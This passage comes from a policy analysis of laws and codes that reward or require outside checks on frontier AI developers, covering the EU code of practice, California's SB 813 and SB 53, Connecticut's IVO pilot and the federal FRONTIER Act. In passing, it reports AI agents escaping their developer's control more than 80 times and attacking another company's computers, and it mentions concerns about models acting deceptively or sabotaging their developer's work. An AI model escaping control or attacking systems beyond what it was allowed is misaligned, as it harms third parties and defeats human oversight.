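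Anthropic's figures are precise enough for the evidence rule to apply, but they omit what a safety evaluator would most want to know, which is whether the safeguard still stops dangerous questions. Suppose a safeguard used to stop 100 biology questions, 5 of them dangerous, and now stops 15, which gives the advertised 85 percent reduction. The safeguard has improved if those 15 include all 5 dangerous questions, but if they include only 2, customers have fewer interruptions while everyone else bears more risk.

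## Legal advantages offered for accepting checks: the European Union, California and Connecticut

Penalties for false claims can make a developer say less without making it accept an outside check. Legislators have also tried offering legal advantages to developers that accept one. The European Union, California and Connecticut have each written such an offer since 2025, and developers may decline all three.

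### What signing the European code is worth

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Since August 2025, companies that put a new one on the European market have had to document it and adopt a copyright policy. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk." Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to meet these requirements, so the European Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, which it published on July 10, 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

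Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the Act either way. A signatory can follow the code to show that it complies. A company that refuses to sign must show this in some other adequate way, and the Commission has suggested that it compare its own measures with the code's and explain any gaps. The Commission also said that signatories could expect fewer requests for information, and the Act requires it to take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. It promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith.

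These advantages apply only to a developer's dealings with the regulator, and they are limited because the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The code gives a developer no defense against an injured person who sues in a national court. The EU's revised product liability rules, which extend strict liability to software, apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026.

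In return, signatories of the safety chapter promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators must have enough access, information and time, and must agree to protect confidential information. The code allows two exceptions:

- The developer can show that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full risk assessment. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known differences that would add risk.
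- The developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A frontier developer will seldom be able to use the first exception for a new flagship model, since such a model is meant to score higher. The second could matter more, because few organizations can do this work and the developer decides who is qualified. But the developer has to justify its decision in a report to the Commission's AI Office. The office also receives any available reports from the evaluators, subject to confidentiality obligations, so European officials may read evidence that the public never sees.

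The chapter also contains a safe harbor for researchers, which American developers have been slow to offer. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market. They may not retaliate, legally or technically, against those who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy. That policy normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

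### Who signed, and who did not

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included about two dozen companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral. None of the leading Chinese developers was on it. Anthropic said the code advanced principles of transparency and safety that the company had long supported. Anthropic already had a policy much like the framework the code requires, so signing probably changed less for it than for a company without one. OpenAI presented its signature as part of a plan to expand in Europe.

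Google signed, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals, or requirements that exposed trade secrets could hold back European AI. Exposing trade secrets is the proprietary cost of disclosure, and Google evidently judged that refusing would harm it more.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright chapter an overreach. It therefore has to prove in its own way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

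Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Commission had advertised the code as a source of legal certainty. These descriptions can both be accurate, because a signatory knows better what the regulator expects but has also made many detailed promises that others can hold it to. Kaplan had a point about outside evaluation, since the Act requires developers to test models with systemic risk but does not clearly require them to use outside testers.

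Neither company singled out independent evaluators as its reason for holding back, and xAI accepted them. So the refusals are weak evidence of how much developers dislike outside checks, and may have had more to do with copyright.

### What changed in August 2026

The offer gave developers little incentive in its first year, because the Commission could not yet fine anyone under these rules. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, which took in about $165 billion in 2024, the maximum would be close to $5 billion.

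The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the developer's documents are not enough or when it suspects a systemic risk. A developer that refuses to sign the code may therefore eventually have to admit an evaluator chosen by the Commission, instead of choosing its own as signatories do. In the disclosure model, a penalty for silence brings in firms that a reward alone would not. The European penalty is for breaking the Act, not for refusing to sign the code, but a developer that hasn't signed has a harder time proving that it complies.

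The signatories' year of leniency also ended that month. Models placed on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so developers still face less pressure over older models.

### California's offer in 2025

California considered a far larger reward. In March 2025, state senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of SB 813, originally a bill about occupational therapists' patient records, with a proposal to protect AI developers from lawsuits if a private body had certified their models.

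The plan came from a wider movement for private regulation of AI, which AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces to two people. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" in which developers must buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators, and Dean Ball argued for a version he calls private governance. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. Under such proposals, the state sets the outcomes it wants and licenses independent verification organizations (IVOs), which compete to certify that developers meet them. Supporters argue that private experts understand the technology better than legislators do and can update their standards faster.

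Fathom sponsored SB 813 and has promoted the model elsewhere. It also had an interest in the result. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), Fathom considered itself one of only a handful of organizations with the expertise to become certifiers.

In the March version, certification at the time of the injury was an affirmative defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional. The law firm Pillsbury called certification a possible "strategic asset" and advised companies to consider it when planning their legal defense and insurance.

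In an example from the Judiciary Committee's staff, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car kills a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The staff added that businesses using a certified model would have a reason not to look for its dangers, because what they found might show that they had caused harm intentionally.

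### How the shield disappeared

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the summaries of each version, which show the protection shrinking and then vanishing.

| Version | What a certificate or audit would do for a developer sued over an injury |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeat the claim, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | Create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which contrary evidence could overcome |
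| January 2026 | Nothing specified |
| July 2026 | Count as relevant evidence, but not settle the case |
| Law signed September 9, 2026 | The same as in July |

The May version already offered limited protection. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes it as a presumption of care that gives way to contrary evidence. Someone who sues for negligence has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would mainly have helped against plaintiffs who had little evidence. It would have been of little use against a claim of strict liability, where care is not a defense. The March version could have defeated both kinds of claim.

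The Judiciary Committee approved the bill with this change 10–0, but the Appropriations Committee held it back on May 23, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). In January 2026, McNerney rewrote the bill without the presumption. The new version would have created a state commission on AI safety, but later amendments removed that too.

The final law no longer includes a legal shield for developers. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no immunity, affirmative defense or presumption of care. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, so a judge or jury may take the audit into account and still find the developer liable.

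This clause probably adds little to what a developer could already do. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, had opposed the 2025 bill, arguing that courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. The final clause nearly writes that argument into law. It also doesn't limit the evidence to defendants' use, so a plaintiff could try to use an unfavorable audit.

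The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency, by January 1, 2028, to set public criteria for designating auditors as IVOs, including expertise and independence, and to decide when to suspend or remove them. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and those that do can't pay it on terms that depend on the result. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law the first of its kind in the nation and describes the framework as voluntary, but mentions no legal benefit for developers that use it.

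### Who opposed the bill, and why

In 2025, consumer lawyers and technology companies' lobbyists both opposed the proposal. The lawyers objected to the liability shield for certified developers itself. So did a coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity, which warned that a certified developer could cut corners under commercial pressure and owe its victims nothing. The coalition also objected to giving public authority to private bodies, and said the best option was to regulate AI like other products that can cause serious harm.

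The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill even though it would have protected their members from lawsuits. The Chamber complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear, and both groups thought the plan gave industry too little say. TechNet wanted the state to build on established international standards bodies.

By July 2026, with the shield gone, the consumer lawyers and the coalition's members were no longer listed as registered opponents, but TechNet was. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes TechNet's complaint that companies would face conflicting standards in different states. The Chamber, which wanted amendments, doubted that a seven-member commission could know enough about every use of AI. Fathom continued to sponsor the bill, joined by several AI safety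 groups.

This history suggests that the shield reduced support for the bill without winning over the industry it was meant to attract. Trade groups do not speak for every developer, and a frontier developer facing many lawsuits might value a shield more than the average member does. But neither committee's list of supporters included a frontier developer.

### AB 1405 and the registry of auditors

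A separate bill, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, dealt with auditors and did not offer developers legal protection. As the Senate Judiciary Committee described it in 2025, auditors would have to enroll with the Government Operations Agency before carrying out audits required by state law. The public could search a central register of auditors and report misconduct by them.

McNerney and Bauer-Kahan planned the two bills as a pair. AB 1405 would register ordinary auditors, and SB 813 would recognize a more expert group. For a time, SB 813 could take effect only if AB 1405 also became law. AB 1405 was still in the Senate Appropriations Committee in July 2026. Legislators dropped the condition before they passed SB 813, so California can designate IVOs with or without the registry.

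A registry could still affect a developer's decision. In a letter on AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other groups wrote that AI auditing had no comprehensive standards and no strong system for disciplining auditors. They wanted auditors to have a duty of confidentiality and to face legal consequences for misconduct. A developer afraid of leaks would have more reason to admit an auditor who could lose the right to work. But trade groups that dislike compulsory audits also have a reason to say auditors are not ready.

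### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut kept a small legal reward for accepting checks. The Connecticut General Assembly first put an IVO pilot in SB 5, a broad AI law, and then replaced it with a similar one in *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. The pilot runs from October 1, 2027, to March 31, 2031.

An applicant proposes which harms it will cover, what level of risk is acceptable, and how it will measure whether the models it verifies stay within that level. According to the official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), a developer can use its verification in court only under these conditions:

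| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who is suing? | A private party; the evidence is inadmissible if the attorney general or a state agency brings the case |
| What for? | Personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model |
| Which harm? | One within the scope the state approved for that verification |
| What disqualifies the developer? | Willful, wanton or reckless conduct; misleading the IVO about something important; failing to make a correction the IVO required |

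If the developer meets the conditions, the jury may hear that an IVO verified the model, but it can still decide that the developer was careless. The main benefit may be procedural, because an outside evaluator's report can face a hearsay objection. A statute that declares the evidence admissible could make it easier to present, depending on how judges read the statute.

If OpenAI had obtained such a verification for how it contains its agents, and the Hugging Face attack had happened in Connecticut during the pilot, OpenAI could have shown the verification to the jury in a lawsuit by Hugging Face over damage to its computers, provided OpenAI had not been reckless. But it could not have used the verification at all if the state's attorney general had sued, as California's did.

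The pilot also carries a risk for developers. Each IVO must share data with the attorney general and send an annual report, so a developer's information may reach an official who can sue it, and verification would not protect the developer in that suit. A cautious lawyer might advise against joining for that reason alone. However, these terms also make it harder for a company to buy a favorable certificate and use it as a defense against the state.

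Connecticut plans to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only fifteen months after it starts. Injury lawsuits often take years, so the state will probably have to judge the pilot before any jury has seen a certificate. The evaluation may consider how many companies have joined.

### What happened when polluters got a similar offer

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has made a comparable offer since 1995. Under its audit policy, revised in 2000, a company can avoid much of the penalty for a violation if it finds the violation itself, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60 days.

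EPA penalties have two parts, one based on how serious the violation was and the other equal to what the company saved by breaking the rules. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays none of the first part. If it meets every condition except having found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program, it pays a quarter. The EPA can still collect the second part in full. For example, a factory that saved $200,000 by not installing equipment and faces another $500,000 for the seriousness of the violation would normally owe $700,000. After disclosing, it would owe $200,000 if it had found the problem through a systematic audit and $325,000 if it had found it by chance.

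The EPA also does not recommend criminal charges against companies that qualify. But it excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious actual harm, and people harmed by the pollution can still sue. The first version of SB 813 would have done nearly the reverse by blocking injured people's claims while leaving the state free to enforce its laws.

By October 1999, about 670 organizations had taken up the offer and disclosed possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico compared these cases with violations the EPA had found by its usual methods. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, and more likely to concern missing reports than emissions. Companies may not have disclosed their worst violations, or their audits may have been better at finding missing paperwork.

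Jodi Short and Michael Toffel reached a more favorable conclusion in two studies. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), they found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they found that facilities that reported their own violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Better-managed companies may be more willing to report violations, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the policy.

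The finding about enforcement is probably the most useful one for AI. The EPA was forgiving penalties that companies had reason to fear, and the Commission has been in a similar position since August 2026. Connecticut's attorney general can sue developers too, but the pilot gives them no relief from such a suit. The comparison is weaker for the checks themselves, because a factory can measure its emissions against a legal limit, but there is no agreed limit on how often an AI agent may escape.

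### How strong a shield should be

Supporters of a strong shield argue that a developer free to refuse a check needs a good reason to accept one, and protection from lawsuits is one of the few things a state can offer that a large company would value. A certifier can demand precautions before anyone gets hurt, whereas a lawsuit comes afterward, when the victims may be unable to prove which model caused the harm or the damage may exceed what the developer can pay.

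Opponents answer that the threat of having to pay damages makes developers look for dangers nobody has listed. A certifier can check only the dangers it thought of. Once certified, a developer has little financial reason to do more, and the victims bear the losses from whatever the certifier missed. The Judiciary Committee's staff also feared that IVOs competing for clients would lower their standards, a problem that grows when developers choose and pay their own auditors.

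An example shows that each side can be right about a different developer. Suppose an accident would cause $200 million of harm and has a 10 percent chance of happening if the developer takes no precautions. Standard precautions cost $6 million and reduce the chance to 5 percent. Extra precautions, which the certifier does not check, cost another $4 million and reduce the chance to 2 percent. Certification costs $3 million, requires the standard precautions, and removes all liability. Each developer chooses the option that costs it least.

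| Share of the harm the developer expects to pay for | Without a shield | With a full shield |
|---|---|---|
| All | Takes every precaution; 2 percent chance of an accident | Gets certified and drops the extra precautions; 5 percent |
| Half | Takes no precautions; 10 percent | Gets certified; 5 percent |
| One fifth | Takes no precautions; 10 percent | Stays out; 10 percent |

Protection from lawsuits makes the first developer less careful and the second more careful. The third expects to lose few lawsuits, so it ignores the protection. Even where the protection prevents some accidents, the victims of those that still happen get no compensation.

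A weak shield attracts none of the three developers. If certification reduced a developer's expected payments by only 10 percent, as favorable evidence might, the saving would not cover the cost of certification. A medium shield can be worse than either a weak or a strong one. If certification cut payments by 60 percent, the first developer would join and drop its extra precautions, but the second would still stay out. These numbers are invented. The first developer drops its extra precautions only because the certifier does not require them. A stricter certifier would reduce that problem, but its certificate would cost more to earn, so fewer developers would want it.

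Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much of the harm developers expect to pay for under present law. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford to pay for most injuries to individual users, so for those claims they are nearer the first row, where a shield does the most damage. For a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth, they would be nearer the third row, where a shield changes little. The case for a shield is strongest between these two rows, and nobody has measured how many of the risks from frontier AI fall there.

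A state could also waive punishment without reducing compensation, much as the EPA does. In 2021, Connecticut did this for data breaches by exempting companies that follow a recognized cybersecurity framework from punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct. The exemption does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or acted willfully or wantonly. Ohio had gone further in 2018, giving such companies an affirmative defense to claims that poor security caused a breach. A rule like Connecticut's for AI would let victims recover their losses in full, so developers would keep most of their reason to prevent accidents. But it would attract only developers that fear punitive damages, and its exceptions would cover many of the cases in which courts award them.

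## Compulsory disclosure and audits: California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

Connecticut's pilot is voluntary, and a developer that doesn't join loses only the reward. But California requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, and Illinois will require them to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would also have a licensed IVO judge whether the biggest developers' plans are good enough.

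### California punishes broken promises

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must address topics listed in the law, such as how the company protects model weights and how it uses outsiders to assess risk. The company mostly decides what to do about each topic, and the law sets no minimum for outside testing.

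The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer violates the law by breaking its framework or by making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. The law excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. An earlier version of the bill also required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in 2025, shortly before Anthropic endorsed the bill.

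A developer that must keep its promises but can choose them has a reason to promise less than it intends to do. Suppose a company plans to have outsiders test a safeguard 12 times a year but has a 30 percent chance of falling short. If it promises 12 tests, it faces an expected penalty of up to $300,000, plus the cost of an investigation. If it promises six, it can still run 12 and faces almost no legal risk, but the public learns only that it will run six. A developer can also weaken its framework before violating it, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

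Outsiders can still hold the company to its framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking. The Midas Project said the framework required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging its developer's work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

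OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed this model could not. The allegation led to no announced penalty. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI rests on more general laws, although it also accuses the company of ignoring its framework.

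The dispute was about the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written itself. Its lawyers could respond by making the next version clearer, which would help everyone, or by promising less, and SB 53 rewards both responses equally.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's model but has a few stricter terms. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days, and large developers must register with a new state office. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

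Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, a check that California dropped. An audit would at least have put the February dispute before someone other than OpenAI and its critics. Once the law requires an audit, the developer no longer decides whether it happens, but the drawbacks of disclosure still give it a reason to limit what the auditor sees or to lobby over who counts as an auditor.

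One state's audit can affect the whole industry because developers train each model once for all markets, so an auditor cannot easily examine a developer's conduct in Illinois alone. A company that wants to do business in Illinois will probably have to open much the same records as it would for a national audit.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and divides developers into three tiers. To enter a higher tier, a developer must pass both a revenue test and an AI spending test, which count its own and its affiliates' totals over the previous 36 months.

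| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties, each added to those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report regularly on risks from internal use |
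| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

Each year, an auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. The auditor would get access to the records, systems and staff reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer could forbid copying or require the auditor to work on its premises. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

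Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and an IVO would judge whether very large developers' frameworks and safeguards were adequate. Without these provisions, the bill would share California's weakness, because a developer could pass the audit by following an undemanding framework.

The IVO would send its report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it before the department saw it. The report would have to describe any important limit on the IVO's access. The public version would also have to describe and justify every redaction. OpenAI's October pilot, in which the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions, would not have met that requirement. Federal and participating state officials could ask the department to review a redaction they thought too broad.

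A developer would have 14 days to say how it would respond to the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would then have a week to say whether the response was adequate. The bill does not generally require the developer to follow the recommendations. But a refusal would be on record with the department, which could write rules making some corrections compulsory.

The IVO's standard would be difficult to apply. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to produce $10 billion of benefits but might cause a $200 billion disaster. With a 1 percent chance of disaster, the expected loss is $2 billion and the model passes. With a 6 percent chance, the expected loss is $12 billion and it fails. Evaluators have no settled method for telling a 1 percent risk from a 6 percent one,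 and predicting the benefits may be just as hard.

The bill gives IVOs a reason to err on the side of warning. The department would have to revoke an IVO's license if models the IVO had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem, had recommended an adequate correction, and could show that the developer's failure to act was to blame.

The bill would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Developers would not get this protection, although the first version of California's SB 813 offered it to them. Shielding only the IVO makes sense if the aim is to attract auditors, since a small nonprofit could not pay the damages from a disaster at a company it had reviewed. The bill would exempt IVO reports from public-records requests, but not from discovery in court.

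Most violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a new violation, so a month-long breach could cost $30 million. That is less than a frontier developer might earn by releasing a model a month before its rivals, so the power to seek a court order may deter more than the fine.

Incident reports could matter as much as audits. The bill counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident. California learned only by demanding answers from OpenAI that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If all of those incidents met the bill's definition, OpenAI would have had to report each one to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

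### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one used only internally by its developer. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model.

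The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if there was no time. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed after a new finding. The developer could challenge the order in federal court in Washington. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

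The bill would also benefit developers by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A company worried about a sudden political decision would at least know what procedure the government had to follow.

### One developer under four laws

Larkspur, an invented developer, has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations. It earned $900 million last year. Over three years, it earned $1.4 billion and spent $6 billion on AI.

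| Law | What Larkspur would have to do | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; report incidents, normally within 15 days | The attorney general, if he investigates |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours; register | A new state office and the attorney general |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | An outside auditor |
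| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Follow a framework that meets federal minimums; hire an auditor every year; report incidents within 72 hours; register | The auditor, for compliance; federal officials and participating state attorneys general |

Larkspur would not need an IVO under the federal bill. If a company with $50 billion of revenue and no AI spending bought it, Larkspur would meet the revenue threshold for the top tier but not the spending threshold. It would need an IVO once the two companies' combined AI spending reached $10 billion over 36 months.

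Under the bill as introduced, Larkspur would probably stop following much of the first three laws. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized." State attorneys general would keep a role in enforcement, because they could sign up to receive reports and sue for the federal penalties.

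Section 9 of the bill exempts general laws that do not target AI developers, as well as rules protecting minors. California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on such general laws, so the bill would do little to help OpenAI fight it. SB 813 might also survive, because developers can choose whether to follow it.

### Preemption as the price of a deal

Congress has been offering the AI industry relief from state laws on increasingly demanding terms. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Later proposals paired relief from state laws with federal duties for developers.

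| Proposal | What states would lose | What developers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Power over AI for ten years | No comparable federal safety duties |
| Discussion draft, June 2026 | Laws on how developers build models, for three years unless Congress renewed the ban | Safety rules for the largest models |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obligations in three areas, with no end date | Annual audits, licensed IVOs and emergency orders |
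| Trahan's summary, November 2026 | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | Not final, because the full text is still to come |

The June draft, the Great American AI Act, was 269 pages long and covered subjects from research funding to school curriculums. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year preemption, Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported. They predicted that the industry would use the provision in court to get state laws struck down. Obernolte and Trahan then moved the safety rules into a separate bill with narrower preemption.

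In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the preemption that remained and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

Under Trahan's summary of November 19, the federal rules would become a floor, and states could set stricter ones. "More protective" will be hard to define, because requiring more detailed public reports could inform the public but also help criminals. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide.

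The bill has made little formal progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced and lists no action since. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December as part of a larger package. By the end of November, Trahan had not released the revised text. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

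Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers, which should strengthen Trahan's position. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, sees support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier developers, but thinks divided government makes their timing and scope uncertain. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a state legislator, a technology lobbyist and a privacy advocate on a December panel all doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year.

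### How far developers changed their minds

In 2023 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency asked the public how to hold AI companies accountable. BSA, a business software trade group, favored companies' own impact assessments and argued that outside audits lacked common standards. The leading AI developers were more open to mandatory oversight. OpenAI supported licensing for future generations of the most capable models, and Anthropic wanted the government to require outside red-teaming before release.

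OpenAI gave up little by its support in 2023, which concerned models that did not exist yet. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required large developers to undergo annual outside audits and made them liable for some failures. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

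By the fall of 2026, OpenAI was asking for safety standards that would bind the whole industry, and Amodei had made outside evaluators the first step in his plan for slowing AI down. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said large developers and safety advocates both supported outside auditing. So the clearest change was that developers had become more willing to accept checks on models they already had. Four common explanations for this lead to somewhat different predictions.

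A developer may support compulsory audits because they would also bind its rivals. A compulsory audit would act like the penalty for refusing in the two-developer game. OpenAI and Anthropic had already admitted evaluators in 2026, so it would raise their costs less than those of a rival that had not. This explanation fits Anthropic well, since Anthropic gave its rivals' conduct as a reason for dropping its pledge to pause. But it poorly explains OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, which would have bound OpenAI's large rivals too.

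Developers may accept audits in exchange for a single federal law that replaces the state laws. No state had a frontier safety law in 2023, so developers had nothing to gain from this trade, but by 2026 three states had one. This timing makes the explanation the most persuasive of the four. Suppose the California and New York laws cost a developer $5 million a year and the federal bill would cost $8 million. Replacing the state laws would then cost the developer $3 million more. If Illinois adds an audit that costs $4 million, replacing all three state laws would instead save $1 million. But if the federal law is only a floor, and stricter state rules still cost $2 million on top of it, the developer would pay $1 million more than under the state laws alone. Whether developers still support the bill after reading Trahan's new text will therefore help test this explanation.

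A large company may welcome a rule that raises its smaller competitors' costs more than its own, but the federal bill would not serve that motive very well. It does not require an audit from a company that has spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years. A company just above that threshold spends an average of about $333 million a year, so a $1 million audit would be 0.3 percent of its AI budget, though staff time and delay could cost more. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which also protects smaller companies.

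Developers may also support audits out of sincere concern about their systems. Anthropic asked for compulsory outside testing before any state law gave it a reason to bargain, which is some evidence of sincerity. OpenAI's own agents have since attacked another company, which gives it reason for concern too. But a worried developer would also want its rivals bound, so concern is hard to tell apart from the first motive. Better evidence would be a company that kept supporting audits after losing preemption and while its rivals escaped them, but no developer has yet been in that position.

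These motives can also coexist in one company, where the safety staff may want the audit and the lobbyists the preemption.

### What the industry still objects to

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said at the December panel that lawmakers should first define what an AI audit measures and which standards it applies. He said these could be the standards of the International Organization for Standardization. His objection is fair when applied to the IVO's balance of benefits and risks, but weaker against the annual audit, because the developer's own framework supplies most of the standard.

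Schruers also warned about conflicting state laws. He gave the example of online safety, where a state may require a company to verify users' ages while another rule limits the data it can collect to do so. The frontier safety laws differ mostly in strictness. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, for instance, also meets California's usual 15-day deadline. Complying with several of these laws is therefore easier than in his example, unless two states require incompatible audits.

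CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reports. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, most of which have nothing to do with frontier safety, so it is of little use for judging the cost of an audit.

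The shortage of auditors may be harder to solve. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has six people. If six companies counted as very large developers and each needed a team of that size, IVOs would have to find 36 specialists, in addition to staff for the annual audits. An IVO would also have to show that it was independent of the industry, but many people with the right experience have worked for developers or depend on them for access.

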